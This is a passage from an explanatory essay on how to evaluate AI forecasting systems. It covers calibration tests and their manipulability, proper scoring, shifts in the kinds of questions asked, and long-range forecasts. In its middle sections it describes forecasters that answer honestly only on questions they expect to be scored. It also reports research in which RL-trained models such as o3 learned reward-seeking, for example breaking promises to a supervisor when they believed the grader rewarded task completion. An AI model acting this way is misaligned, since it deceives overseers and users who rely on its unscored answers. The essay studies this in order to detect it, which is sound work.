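The official could require the forecaster to announce a whole theory at the start, including what it would forecast after every possible run of earlier outcomes. There are then tests that no strategy is sure to pass. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) gave the first, using the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructed one without that assumption.

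Pomatto illustrates the idea with a forecaster who announces a theory about a sequence of white and black swans. The tester finds a number n such that, if the theory is right, there is less than a 5% chance of seeing n white swans first and a black one later. The forecaster fails if this happens, so a true expert fails less than 5% of the time. If the theory is that each swan has an independent 1% chance of being black, n is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. An impostor can choose at random among several theories, each with its own n, but will fail whichever one is chosen if the swans stay white past the largest n and a black one then appears.

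The drawback is that the test may never deliver a pass. However many white swans have appeared, a black one may still come. The test is also weak, since almost everyone passes if a black swan appears early, whether or not they know anything. Olszewski and Sandroni's version is stronger, because an impostor is sure to fail on a set of sequences that is "large" in a topological sense. But Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) concede in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that this kind of largeness doesn't indicate how likely the test is to catch an impostor.

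A whole theory is also too long for a human expert to write down, since on 100 yes/no questions asked in sequence it contains 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 forecasts. But a developer could keep a frozen copy of an AI system and let the official ask what it would have forecast if earlier events had gone differently. Someone would have to invent the news for each alternative history, and the system might detect that the news was invented.

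A tester who knows something about the process can also do better. Suppose everyone agrees that each swan has the same unknown chance of being black, and the forecaster must give a single, final figure for that chance. After 1,000 swans, the tester can accept only a figure within 3 percentage points of the observed frequency, and an impostor who guesses at random will pass about 6% of the time. But this works only because the forecaster may not express doubt. If it may assign probabilities to many possible chances and update them as swans appear, its theory belongs to the class called exchangeable, in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Sandroni and Shmaya constructed a test for this class that resists manipulation given infinite data, but proved that with finite data, any test that reliably passes experts can also be passed by a forecaster who knows nothing about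 the process. Olszewski and Sandroni add that a tester who knew the process was this simple could learn it from the data and wouldn't need the forecaster. Few people would claim that wars or pandemics follow such a process.

Testing several forecasters together is more practical. Shmaya describes two such results, one by Feinberg and Stewart and one by Al-Najjar and Weinstein. Suppose an expert correctly gives a 90% chance of rain on half the days and 10% on the rest, while an impostor says 50% every day. The impostor is calibrated when judged alone, but it rains on 90% of the days when the expert says 90%, so the impostor's 50% is wrong on those days. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test compares how much probability each of two forecasters gave to the outcomes that occurred. An impostor passes against a true expert only if its forecasts happen to be close to the expert's. The method requires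 at least one real expert among those tested, and there may be none on the ministry's question about a new pathogen.

Some researchers have instead limited how much computation the forecaster may use. Such a limit can rule out the most demanding manipulations. Lehrer notes that no computer could carry out the scheme that passes every calibration test a computer could run. But the limit doesn't stop the two-forecast algorithm, which needs only a few additions per question.

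The remaining option is to compare the forecaster's proper score with that of a reference forecast, as the benchmarks already do. This measures how much the forecaster improves on the reference instead of giving a pass/fail verdict.

### Why ignorance shows in the score

On the eight rounds in the table, the ignorant forecaster had a Brier score of 0.3125, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Its forecasts depended only on its own past errors and on random draws, so they contained no information about the next event. If unrelated questions arrive in random order, the events it gives a 75% chance happen about as often as those it gives a 25% chance. Its discrimination therefore tends to zero, however well calibrated it becomes.

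Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that a tester looking for expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone. They split the score into miscalibration, as in Murphy's formula, and refinement, which is the average variance of outcomes among events that received the same forecast. Refinement equals Murphy's uncertainty minus discrimination, and knowledge reduces it. If rain nearly always comes in two-day spells, a forecaster who has noticed this can put the second days of spells in one group and the days after them in another. If the pattern holds 90% of the time, the variance within each group is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against 0.25 for a group that is half wet and half dry.

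A real expert would have to throw away knowledge to follow the calibration algorithm. Foster and Hart found a method, which they named calibeating, that improves calibration without that loss. It replaces each forecast of p with the share of events that happened on the earlier occasions when the forecaster said p. In the long run, the new forecasts score better than the originals by at least the originals' miscalibration. This holds for any sequence of events and forecasts, even one that an adversary chooses.

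Suppose a forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, but it rains on every odd day and no even day. The forecaster scores 0.0625 every day, all of it from miscalibration. The corrected forecasts match the originals on the first two days because there is no history to use. On day 3 the forecaster says 75% again. Rain followed the only earlier 75% forecast, so the corrected forecast is 100%, and the corrected forecasts are right every day from then on.

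Corrected forecasts take longer to overtake the originals when events are noisier. Forecaster C, who said 95% and 5% when 80% and 20% were right, had a miscalibration of 0.0225. If C's overconfidence is steady, the corrected forecasts will on average overtake C's after about 60 questions. A guarantee that covers every possible sequence takes longer, because learning the right figure for a forecast used n times can add as much as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n to the total squared error. For C's two forecasts, used equally often, the guaranteed gain becomes positive after about 550 questions.

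Calibeating also makes beating a reference forecast weaker evidence of skill. Someone who copies a miscalibrated reference forecast and corrects it in this way will eventually beat it without knowing anything about the events. An entrant could beat C by 0.0225 like this and appear to have found information that C lacks. The official should therefore correct the reference forecast first and then check whether the entrant still beats it.

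### Honesty only when a score is expected

Scoring against a good reference rules out a forecaster that knows nothing. But a forecaster could know as much as its record suggests and still report what it believes only on questions it expects someone to score. On those questions, its forecasts would be identical to those of an honest forecaster with the same knowledge, so no statistic computed from the record could distinguish the two.

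Bayes' rule makes this exact. The odds that the forecaster is conditionally honest, after seeing the record, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

(probability of the record if conditionally honest) / (probability of the record if always honest) = 1.

Suppose the official starts with a 5% suspicion that the system is conditionally honest. The suspicion will still be 5% after a thousand excellent forecasts, or a million. Suppose also that the system knows as much as forecaster B, whose honest forecasts of 80% and 20% score 0.16. On an unscored question, it could do no worse than say 0% when it believes 80%, or 100% when it believes 20%, for an expected score of 0.8. The official's expected score on unscored questions could therefore be as bad as 0.95 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.192. A longer record can't lower that figure, and if the system is conditionally honest, its error on unscored questions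 has no bound except the worst possible score. Distribution shift also makes a scored record a poor guide to unscored questions, but here the unscored questions may be exactly like the scored ones in subject, difficulty and date.

The argument depends on the forecaster being able to tell which questions will be scored. If the official collects all the forecasts first and then randomly chooses which to score, each has the same chance r of being scored. Under the Brier score, reporting p instead of a belief q adds r(p − q)² to the expected penalty. The expected penalty is still lowest at p = q, so a forecaster that cares only about its score will report its beliefs on every question. One with something to gain from a false forecast will weigh that gain against the added penalty, which may be small. If one forecast in ten is scored, misstating a probability by 30 percentage points adds 0.009.

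Random scoring also fails for forecasts that won't be scored. A system asked whether a pandemic will occur within five years can infer that nobody will settle the question before the ministry acts, and probably not before the developer has replaced the system.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Conditional honesty is a concern because the way AI systems are trained could encourage it. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do the task well, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second outcome reward-seeking. The researchers face the same obstacle as the official, because a reward-seeking model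 and one that has learned to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

Their solution was to change what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one behaviour and another authority, such as the user or the developer's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as the rate of a behaviour in the copy trained to believe the grader prefers it, minus the rate in the copy trained to believe the grader prefers the opposite. A model whose behaviour doesn't depend on either authority's preferences has a gap of zero.

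Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless matters of programming style, though the strength of the trend varied. Their preferences between other pairs of authorities changed much less.

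The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. An open-weight OpenAI model that others had trained to cheat on coding tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. When the researchers trained models to flatter one authority, the largest gap on a set of short programming tasks was always for that authority.

The o3 experiment is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it expects to earn credit for. It is weaker evidence about forecasters, because the tests concerned programming and honesty about tasks, and the versions of o3 had not had the safety training that a released model gets. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published versions from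 before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear.

Other work tries to explain when such a tendency spreads. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If s measures how strongly each response shows a trait, and w is the weight that one training step gives the response relative to the average, the average level of the trait changes by

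Cov(w, s).

Reasoning about the grader becomes more common in training if responses that include it tend to earn more reward, even if the grader never checks for it. Suppose half of a model's responses include such reasoning and earn an average reward of 0.6, the others average 0.5, and each training step weights responses in proportion to reward. The weights are then 1.09 and 0.91. The covariance between a response's weight and whether it includes the reasoning is 0.045, so the share of responses that include it rises from 50% to 54.5% in one step. After ten steps it is 86%.

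In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents such measurements as a way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One hypothesis, from *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that helps in only one environment out of fifty is reinforced only when that environment comes up, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all fifty. The hypothesis rests on a toy model, in which reward-seeking needs more varied training to win out if it is rarer at the start. If the hypothesis is right, adding more kinds of scored question to a forecaster's training could improve its record while making conditional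 honesty more likely.

Models don't need instructions to find such strategies. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained models in four games with built-in loopholes, one involving compliance that depends on context, and the models often learned to exploit them. A model may also correctly recognise a test of its alignment but be wrong about which behaviour the test rewards, as OpenAI researchers found. By the end of one training run, they sometimes had trouble telling whether a model thought it was being tested. A forecaster that misjudged what was rewarded could be dishonest on scored questions too, which would at least damage its record.

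Forecasting has one advantage over most tasks here. When the reward is a proper score based on real outcomes, a model pleases the grader by reporting honestly and has little room to fool it. This protects the scored questions, but where no outcome will arrive, a reward-seeker has no score to aim at. Its forecast might be honest out of habit or might follow whatever the reader seems to want. The official could test for this with Højmark and colleagues' method, by giving two copies of a forecaster opposite information about whether a set of questions will be scored. If the copies' forecasts differ, something other than the evidence is influencing them.

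### A predictor without goals

Some researchers hope to build a forecaster that has no motive to misreport. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it but would not pursue goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to calculate the probability of an answer, allowing for how uncertain the theories are. They suggest using the system to speed up research and to serve as a guardrail on AI systems that act.

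A system that only calculated the probability of a pandemic given the data would appeal to the official because it would forecast the same way on scored and unscored questions. That probability does not depend on whether anyone will score the answer. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and acts on that representation, so under their definition such a system could earn high rewards without being reward-seeking.

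The main objection is that developers would still have to train the system, and training only approximates the intended calculation. If they select for accuracy on questions with known answers, they face the original problem again, because a goalless predictor and a conditionally honest one would earn the same score. Since a good record can't show that the system has no goals, Bengio and colleagues would need evidence from its design or inner workings.

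A system without goals of its own may also end up serving somebody else's. Developers can build an agent around a predictor by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve some aim, and the resulting system would have a motive to mislead. Even without such a motive, a Scientist AI with poor theories of how new pathogens spread would give the official a badly wrong forecast. And if its forecasts influence events, selecting for accuracy could favour self-fulfilling forecasts, even though the system has no goals.

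The case for Scientist AI is best understood as a reason to lower the 5% suspicion for a system that is actually built this way. How far to lower it depends on how well outsiders can verify the design. Most of today's leading forecasting systems run on general-purpose models trained by reinforcement learning, often with tools for searching the web and running code, so the argument does not apply to them.

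## Carrying a record over to new kinds of questions

A forecaster without goals can still do badly on subjects it understands poorly, and a good record on other subjects won't reveal this. So the ministry official needs to know which past questions, if any, are comparable to the one about the new pathogen.

### Comparable questions and changed mixtures

The official can treat the new question like one from the record if the new and past questions are exchangeable. Questions are exchangeable when every ordering of their scores is equally probable, so there is no reason beforehand to expect the forecaster to do worse on the last question than on the first. The expected score on the new question then equals the expected average of the past scores. If the record has 99 questions and no scores tie, the new score has a 1% chance of being the worst of the 100 and a 10% chance of being among the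 worst ten.

A question can fail this condition even when its subject is familiar. Suppose the ministry consults the system only when its own epidemiologists disagree. Those questions are probably harder than the health questions in the record, so the system's past average on health would overstate how well it will do on them. Replacing the model behind the system also breaks exchangeability, because the old scores came from a different model.

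Often the new questions belong to the same kinds as the old ones, but in different proportions. Let S_k be the average past score on questions of kind k, and w_k the share of the new questions that are of that kind. If old and new questions are exchangeable within each kind, the expected score is

Σ w_k S_k.

An invented record shows how much this can matter:

| Kind of question | Past Brier score | Share of the record | Share of the ministry's questions |
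|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.08 | 60% | 10% |
| Economy | 0.16 | 30% | 30% |
| Health | 0.24 | 10% | 60% |

The system's average on its own record is 0.12, but the ministry should expect 0.20. It would get the same answer by weighting each past question by its kind's share of the new questions divided by that kind's share of the record. A health question then has a weight of 6 and an election question 1/6. Such uneven weights make the estimate less precise. In a record of 300 questions, the 30 on health would supply 60% of the total weight, and the estimate would be about as precise as a plain average over 77 questions.

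Published averages also depend on weights that someone other than the user chose. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark weights dataset questions and market questions equally in its overall score, although the questions that have resolved so far are mostly dataset questions with short horizons. A user with different priorities can reweight the separate scores if the developer publishes them.

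Reweighting fails for a kind of question with no past cases, because there is no S_k to put into the formula and the weight would be the new share divided by zero.

### The worst-case bound

A Brier score can't be worse than 1, so the official can still calculate a limit. If a share u of the new questions is of an unseen kind and the rest are exchangeable with a record that averages S, the expected score is at most

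(1 − u)S + u.

With a past score of 0.12 and 10% of the new questions of an unseen kind, the bound is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.208. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the system's guaranteed lead over it shrinks from 0.13 to 0.042. If more than about 15% of the new questions are of an unseen kind, the bound is worse than 0.25. The official's question about the new pathogen is a single question of an unseen kind, so u is 100% and the bound is 1, which any forecast satisfies. The log score has no worst possible value, so it gives no bound for any u above zero.

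A tighter limit requires an assumption. If the official assumes that the system does no worse on the unseen kind of question than on its worst known kind, 0.24, the limit falls from 0.208 to 0.132. The record can't confirm this assumption, but evidence on how much accuracy varies between known kinds can make it more or less plausible.

### How much accuracy varies by subject

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four language models 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, 25 on each of six subjects. The questions dated from January to July 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the models could not search the web.

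| Subject | Share right, range over four models | GPT-5's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84–88% | 0.14 |
| Politics | 64–72% | 0.21 |
| Technology | 64–72% | 0.24 |
| Entertainment | 52–68% | 0.24 |
| Finance | 40–56% | 0.26 |
| Sports | 48–60% | 0.28 |

GPT-5 scored much better than a constant 50% forecast on geopolitics, but worse on finance and sports. With 25 questions per subject, the gap between the top and bottom rows is probably real, but the order in the middle could be luck. GPT-5 may not have known more about geopolitics, because many geopolitical questions ask whether something dramatic will happen, and usually it doesn't. If 84% of the geopolitics questions had resolved No, a constant forecast of 16% would have scored 0.134, slightly better than GPT-5.

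Some of the study's other Brier scores can't be correct. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions right but has a listed score of 0.40. A forecaster that gives its chosen answer at least a 50% chance scores at most 0.25 on a question it gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, so the worst possible score with 22 right answers is 0.34. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, and the study may have scored a model that answered No with 85% confidence as if it had given Yes an 85% chance.

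Karkar and Chopra also attribute the variation to how people ask the questions, but their experiment changed the news supplied with the questions, not the wording. Adding up to ten news extracts improved GPT-5's score on sports from 0.28 to 0.23 and worsened its score on entertainment from 0.24 to 0.27. In one case, a model without news correctly predicted that applications to a training programme called MATS would open in March. With news, it interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer to No.

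The models in that test are old. The specialised systems of 2026 do much more research, and their relative strengths look different. Astral Codex Ten judged in July 2026 that the best bots were slightly better than top humans in finance and slightly worse in everything else, partly because a bot had won a Metaculus tournament devoted to finance. Those bots may still have poor absolute scores on finance, since market movements are hard for everybody to predict. The official needs to know both a system's absolute score on a subject and how it compares with human experts, because it can beat them on a subject that neither predicts well.

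### Rules that worked on last year's questions

A developer who knows that accuracy varies by subject may try to use a different method for each. Wang (2026) tested this idea in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, using ForecastBench questions and simple programs that imitate the parts of an AI forecaster. One program looked up how often a statistic had risen in the past, another combined pieces of evidence, and a third took the median of several forecasts. For each source of questions, a routing rule then picked the program that had scored best on a set of questions from July 2024.

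The routing rule scored 0.1949 on a set of questions from October 2025, while using the historical program for nearly everything scored 0.1876 (lower is better). Choosing the best program for each source after seeing the results on those same questions would have scored 0.1844. Routing by source could therefore have improved the score by at most 0.0032, but the developer's rule made it worse by 0.0073. People wrote the 2024 questions and a language model wrote the 2025 ones, so a change of author may have been enough to make the rule fail.

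Recalibration failed in the same way. Wang took a hand-written routing rule and corrected its forecasts for each source's miscalibration in 2024, which worsened the score from 0.1846 to 0.2004. A single correction for all sources worsened it less, to 0.1882. Both corrections relied on miscalibration staying the same from one set to the next, and here it did not.

Wang also routed questions by features such as how much historical data was available, and refitted the thresholds as each new set resolved. Over 16 later sets, this version averaged 0.1839, better than the 0.1867 for thresholds frozen in 2024. But the historical program alone averaged 0.1841, so the refitting gave no clear gain over a simple method. Because the programs only imitate an AI forecaster, these results are better evidence about choosing rules from a record than about the accuracy of any real system.

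### Forecasts of AI progress

The best-documented failure to carry forecasting skill over to a new subject concerns AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI solved one in September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the result came from OpenAI and showed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion break down in some cases. The 5% forecast received a Brier score of 0.9025.

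The forecast was broadly in line with other estimates at the time. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the prizes were announced, which suggests a base rate of about 4% a year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveyed 339 experts, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years.

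A single miss is weak evidence of a flaw, because one in 20 of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 5% should happen. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the forecasters are flawed on this subject, meaning that events they put at 5% really happen 30% of the time. A miss is six times as likely if they are flawed, so the reader's suspicion rises to 60%. That is a large change, but it still leaves a 40% chance that the forecasters are calibrated and the miss was bad luck.

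Other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected, but the best score reached 94% by September. Todd had also forecast a score of 23% on a hard programming test by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium difficulty was about 2054. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

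These misses are correlated. If AI improves faster than expected, it will beat expectations on mathematics, programming and revenue at once, just as one election can settle many questions. Todd also compiled the list after the surprise, which makes misses in that direction more likely to appear on it. The pattern also has exceptions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was roughly right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. An author at Planned Obsolescence who took part in the survey was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

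Errors repeated over several years are more likely to reflect a flaw than luck alone, at least in human forecasts of AI capabilities, though Alexander notes that some experts see no problem to explain. Todd offers a plausible cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 often fell halfway between the new trend and a return to the old one. Expecting a return to normal works well on most subjects, which may be why forecasters with excellent general records did worst. There is much less evidence about AI systems that make forecasts, few of which have a long record of predicting AI capabilities.

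Todd found that AI company leaders were the most accurate group, and only a little too optimistic. This doesn't show that they are the best forecasters. They have commercial reasons to predict fast progress in any year, and in a slow period the same predictions would have been far too optimistic, so their accuracy may have been luck.

Skill at predicting AI capabilities may not carry over to other subjects either. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then act as agents. Its political and cultural predictions mostly did not, including a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo's division into technical and political claims is informal, but the explanation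 is sensible, since a populist backlash can't be predicted by extrapolating a trend.

Users can also dismiss a forecast they dislike by claiming that its subject is unfamiliar to the AI. A blogger at Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. The forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, who supports such a treaty, dismissed them as outside the systems' range, but admitted to doing so the first time the forecasts challenged a cherished belief. The objection may be right, but users can guard against bias by deciding which questions count as unfamiliar before they see any forecasts.

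### Weather, the longest record

Weather forecasting has the longest scored record of any field, and AI models now do very well at it. Two studies from 2025 tested whether the models also do well on events more extreme than any in their training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on weather data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above removed. They tested both on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so their average scores gave no reason to prefer one to the other, but the version trained without the stronger storms could not accurately forecast the Category 5 cyclones.

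Results were more encouraging when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The model then had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. It handled a new place better than a new intensity. Whether a question is of a new kind therefore depends on which features of the question the forecaster relies on, and a user may not know that in advance.

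*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares leading AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models had matched or beaten the physics-based model on standard benchmarks, but on real record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model made smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The AI models tended to predict records that were too mild, and their errors were larger the further an event exceeded the old record.

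Looking only at days that broke a weather record favours a model that predicts extremes too often, since its false alarms don't count. But the AI models also predicted too few records overall, which this bias can't explain. The models in both studies date from 2022 and 2023, so newer ones may do better. The physics-based model's equations describe air and water in an unprecedented heatwave as well as in an ordinary one, an advantage that no history of past scores provides. For a new pathogen, the official would want a theory of transmission that applies equally well to outbreaks unlike past ones, but epidemiology has no theory as dependable as atmospheric physics.

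### Separate records for separate conditions

The most direct remedy is to keep separate scores for each kind of question and rely on the system only where its score is good. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DreamLedger*, built such a record for robots, which act on predictions about places they cannot yet see. The software registers each prediction a robot uses as a claim and checks it against later observations. It sorts the results by operating condition, region and how far ahead the prediction extended. When the success rate in a category is too low, the robot takes another look or relies on a shorter prediction.

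On a task of moving objects on a table, the method's failure rate was 4.8 percentage points lower than that of refusing the same number of predictions at random (95% interval 0.8 to 8.7). The method assumes that predictions within a category are exchangeable. If a category has fewer than 25 settled claims, the software merges it with similar ones until the total is at least 25. Even 25 claims give only a rough estimate, since 20 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 61% to 91%.

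A ministry that copied this design would find no cases under "new pathogens, five years ahead". Merging categories would eventually produce 25 cases under a label such as "health", but most might concern drug approvals within three months. The software would then report a success rate for the official's question, but that rate would be reliable only if merging the categories was justified. The ministry does have one advantage over the robot, which can check a prediction only by going to the place concerned. The ministry can see how world events turn out whether or not anyone relied on the forecast, so it can keep scoring the system's forecasts in categories where it doesn't yet trust them.

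### Multicalibration

Separate records become thin when groups overlap, as with questions that are about health, about Africa and due within a month. Multicalibration handles this by requiring calibration within every group on a chosen list. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Multicalibration*, along with a procedure for achieving it:

1. Search for a group and a stated probability where the observed frequency is too far from the forecast.
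2. Move those forecasts to the observed frequency.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

The procedure must end, because every correction improves the Brier score. If the corrected forecasts are a share s of all the questions and were wrong by d, the average score falls by s × d². For the system whose opposite errors on epidemics and sport cancelled out, each correction lowers the average by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so the two together take it from 0.16 to 0.12.

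A multicalibrated forecaster stays calibrated when the mixture of groups changes. If its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time in every group, they do so in any combination of groups. This assumes that each group behaves as it did before, which was not true of the sources in Wang's test. The groups must also be large enough that the corrections don't just fit noise. The guarantee covers only the listed groups, so it doesn't extend to a pathogen unlike any on the list. Lehrer's theorem also implies that being multicalibrated doesn't show that a forecaster has knowledge.

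### Conformal prediction

For numerical forecasts, such as next week's hospital admissions, conformal prediction uses past errors to put an interval around the next forecast. Suppose the ministry sorts the errors from 99 past forecasts by size and the 90th smallest is 40 admissions. If the next forecast is 500, the interval is 460 to 540. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than 40 and the true figure falls within the interval. The method needs no theory of hospital admissions and works for any forecaster, but the guarantee no longer holds if an epidemic makes the next week unlike the previous 99.

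Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability by adjusting the interval after every outcome. Let α be the miss rate the ministry wants, and α_t the rate it uses to set the interval at step t. After each outcome,

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Adding up the steps shows that after T outcomes, the gap between the actual miss rate and α is exactly the total change in α_t divided by γT. The method gives an unlimited interval when α_t falls below 0 and an empty one when it rises above 1, so α_t can never move far outside that range. Starting from α_t = 0.1, the gap is therefore at most 0.95/(0.05T), or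 about 19/T. After 1,000 weeks, the miss rate must be between 8.1% and 11.9%, however admissions behave.

The guarantee applies only to the average over the whole period, so the intervals could miss for several weeks running at the start of an epidemic, when the ministry most needs them, and make up for it later by being too wide. The method also needs regular outcomes to correct itself. A question that resolves once, five years from now, provides none before the decision.

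### Detecting novelty and widening the forecast

The remedies described so far all work better if someone notices that a question is new. A novelty detector measures how far a question is from those in the record, for example by comparing numerical summaries of the texts, and flags it if few past questions were as unusual. If 4 of 199 past questions were at least as unusual as the new one, then the share at least that unusual, counting the new question itself, is (4 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 2.5%. A 5% threshold would flag this question, but also about one in 20 familiar ones by mistake.

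Detecting unseen questions can lower the worst-case bound considerably. In the example where 10% of questions are unseen, an official who recognised them all and replaced the system's forecasts for them with 50% would lower the bound from 0.208 to 0.133. Recognising half of them would lower it to 0.171.

A question may be new in a way that its wording doesn't show. "Will AI solve a Millennium problem this year?" looks like thousands of other questions about whether something will happen by a deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer suggested that a question about AI solving such a problem had little history to go on and might be harder than others, but the superforecaster said it hadn't felt harder. A detector based on the forecaster's own sense of difficulty would probably have missed that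 the question was new.

Once the official has identified a new kind of question, the simplest response is to move the forecast towards a base rate. If the system's forecast is p, the base rate is b and trust in the system is λ, a number between 0 and 1, the new forecast is λp + (1 − λ)b. This assumes the base rate comes from cases like the present one. On the Millennium question, the base rate of 4% came from a period when only humans were working on the problems, so moving the 5% forecast towards it would have made the forecast slightly worse.

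Moving the forecast towards 50% instead protects against overconfidence in either direction. A forecast halfway between 5% and 50% is 27.5%, which would have scored 0.526 on the Millennium question instead of 0.9025. But the same adjustment worsens the average score on events that really are as unlikely as forecast. *AI Forecasting in 2026* recommends recalibrating and capping AI forecasts after they are made, and on familiar questions a developer can use the record to see how large the adjustment should be. For a new kind of question, the official has to guess. Under the Brier score, raising a forecast improves the average score only if the events happen more often than the midpoint between the old forecast and the new one. Moving the system's 15% for a pandemic halfway to 50% gives 32.5%, so it would help only if events that get a 15% forecast on such questions happen more than about 24%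 of the time.

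## Judging forecasts that take years to resolve

If the official moves the system's forecast from 15% to 32.5%, nobody can check for five years whether that was an improvement, and by then the ministry will have decided whether to spend the money. Research on long-range forecasts is slow for the same reason. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment on forecasts ten or more years ahead takes at least ten years, and that most arguments about whether such forecasting is possible rest on anecdotes.

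An AI forecasting system will probably be gone by the time its long-term forecasts resolve. It depends on a model, a prompt and a search service, any of which can disappear. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to test a leading system that other researchers had published in February 2024, but they could not reproduce it because it relied on a Google news service that was no longer available.

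A five-year track record usually comes from an earlier version of the AI system now on offer. Suppose the developer replaces the system once a year, and each replacement changes its average Brier score on long questions by an independent, unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 (an illustrative figure). After five replacements, the standard deviation of the total change is √5 × 0.01 = 0.022. Scoring more of the first version's forecasts would not reduce this uncertainty.

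The developer can help by keeping the old version running. If the old and new versions answer the same open questions and their forecasts never differ by more than 3 percentage points, their Brier scores on any of those questions can't differ by more than 0.06, however the question resolves. If their forecasts often differ by much more, the old record is a poor guide to the new system.

### What a young record leaves out

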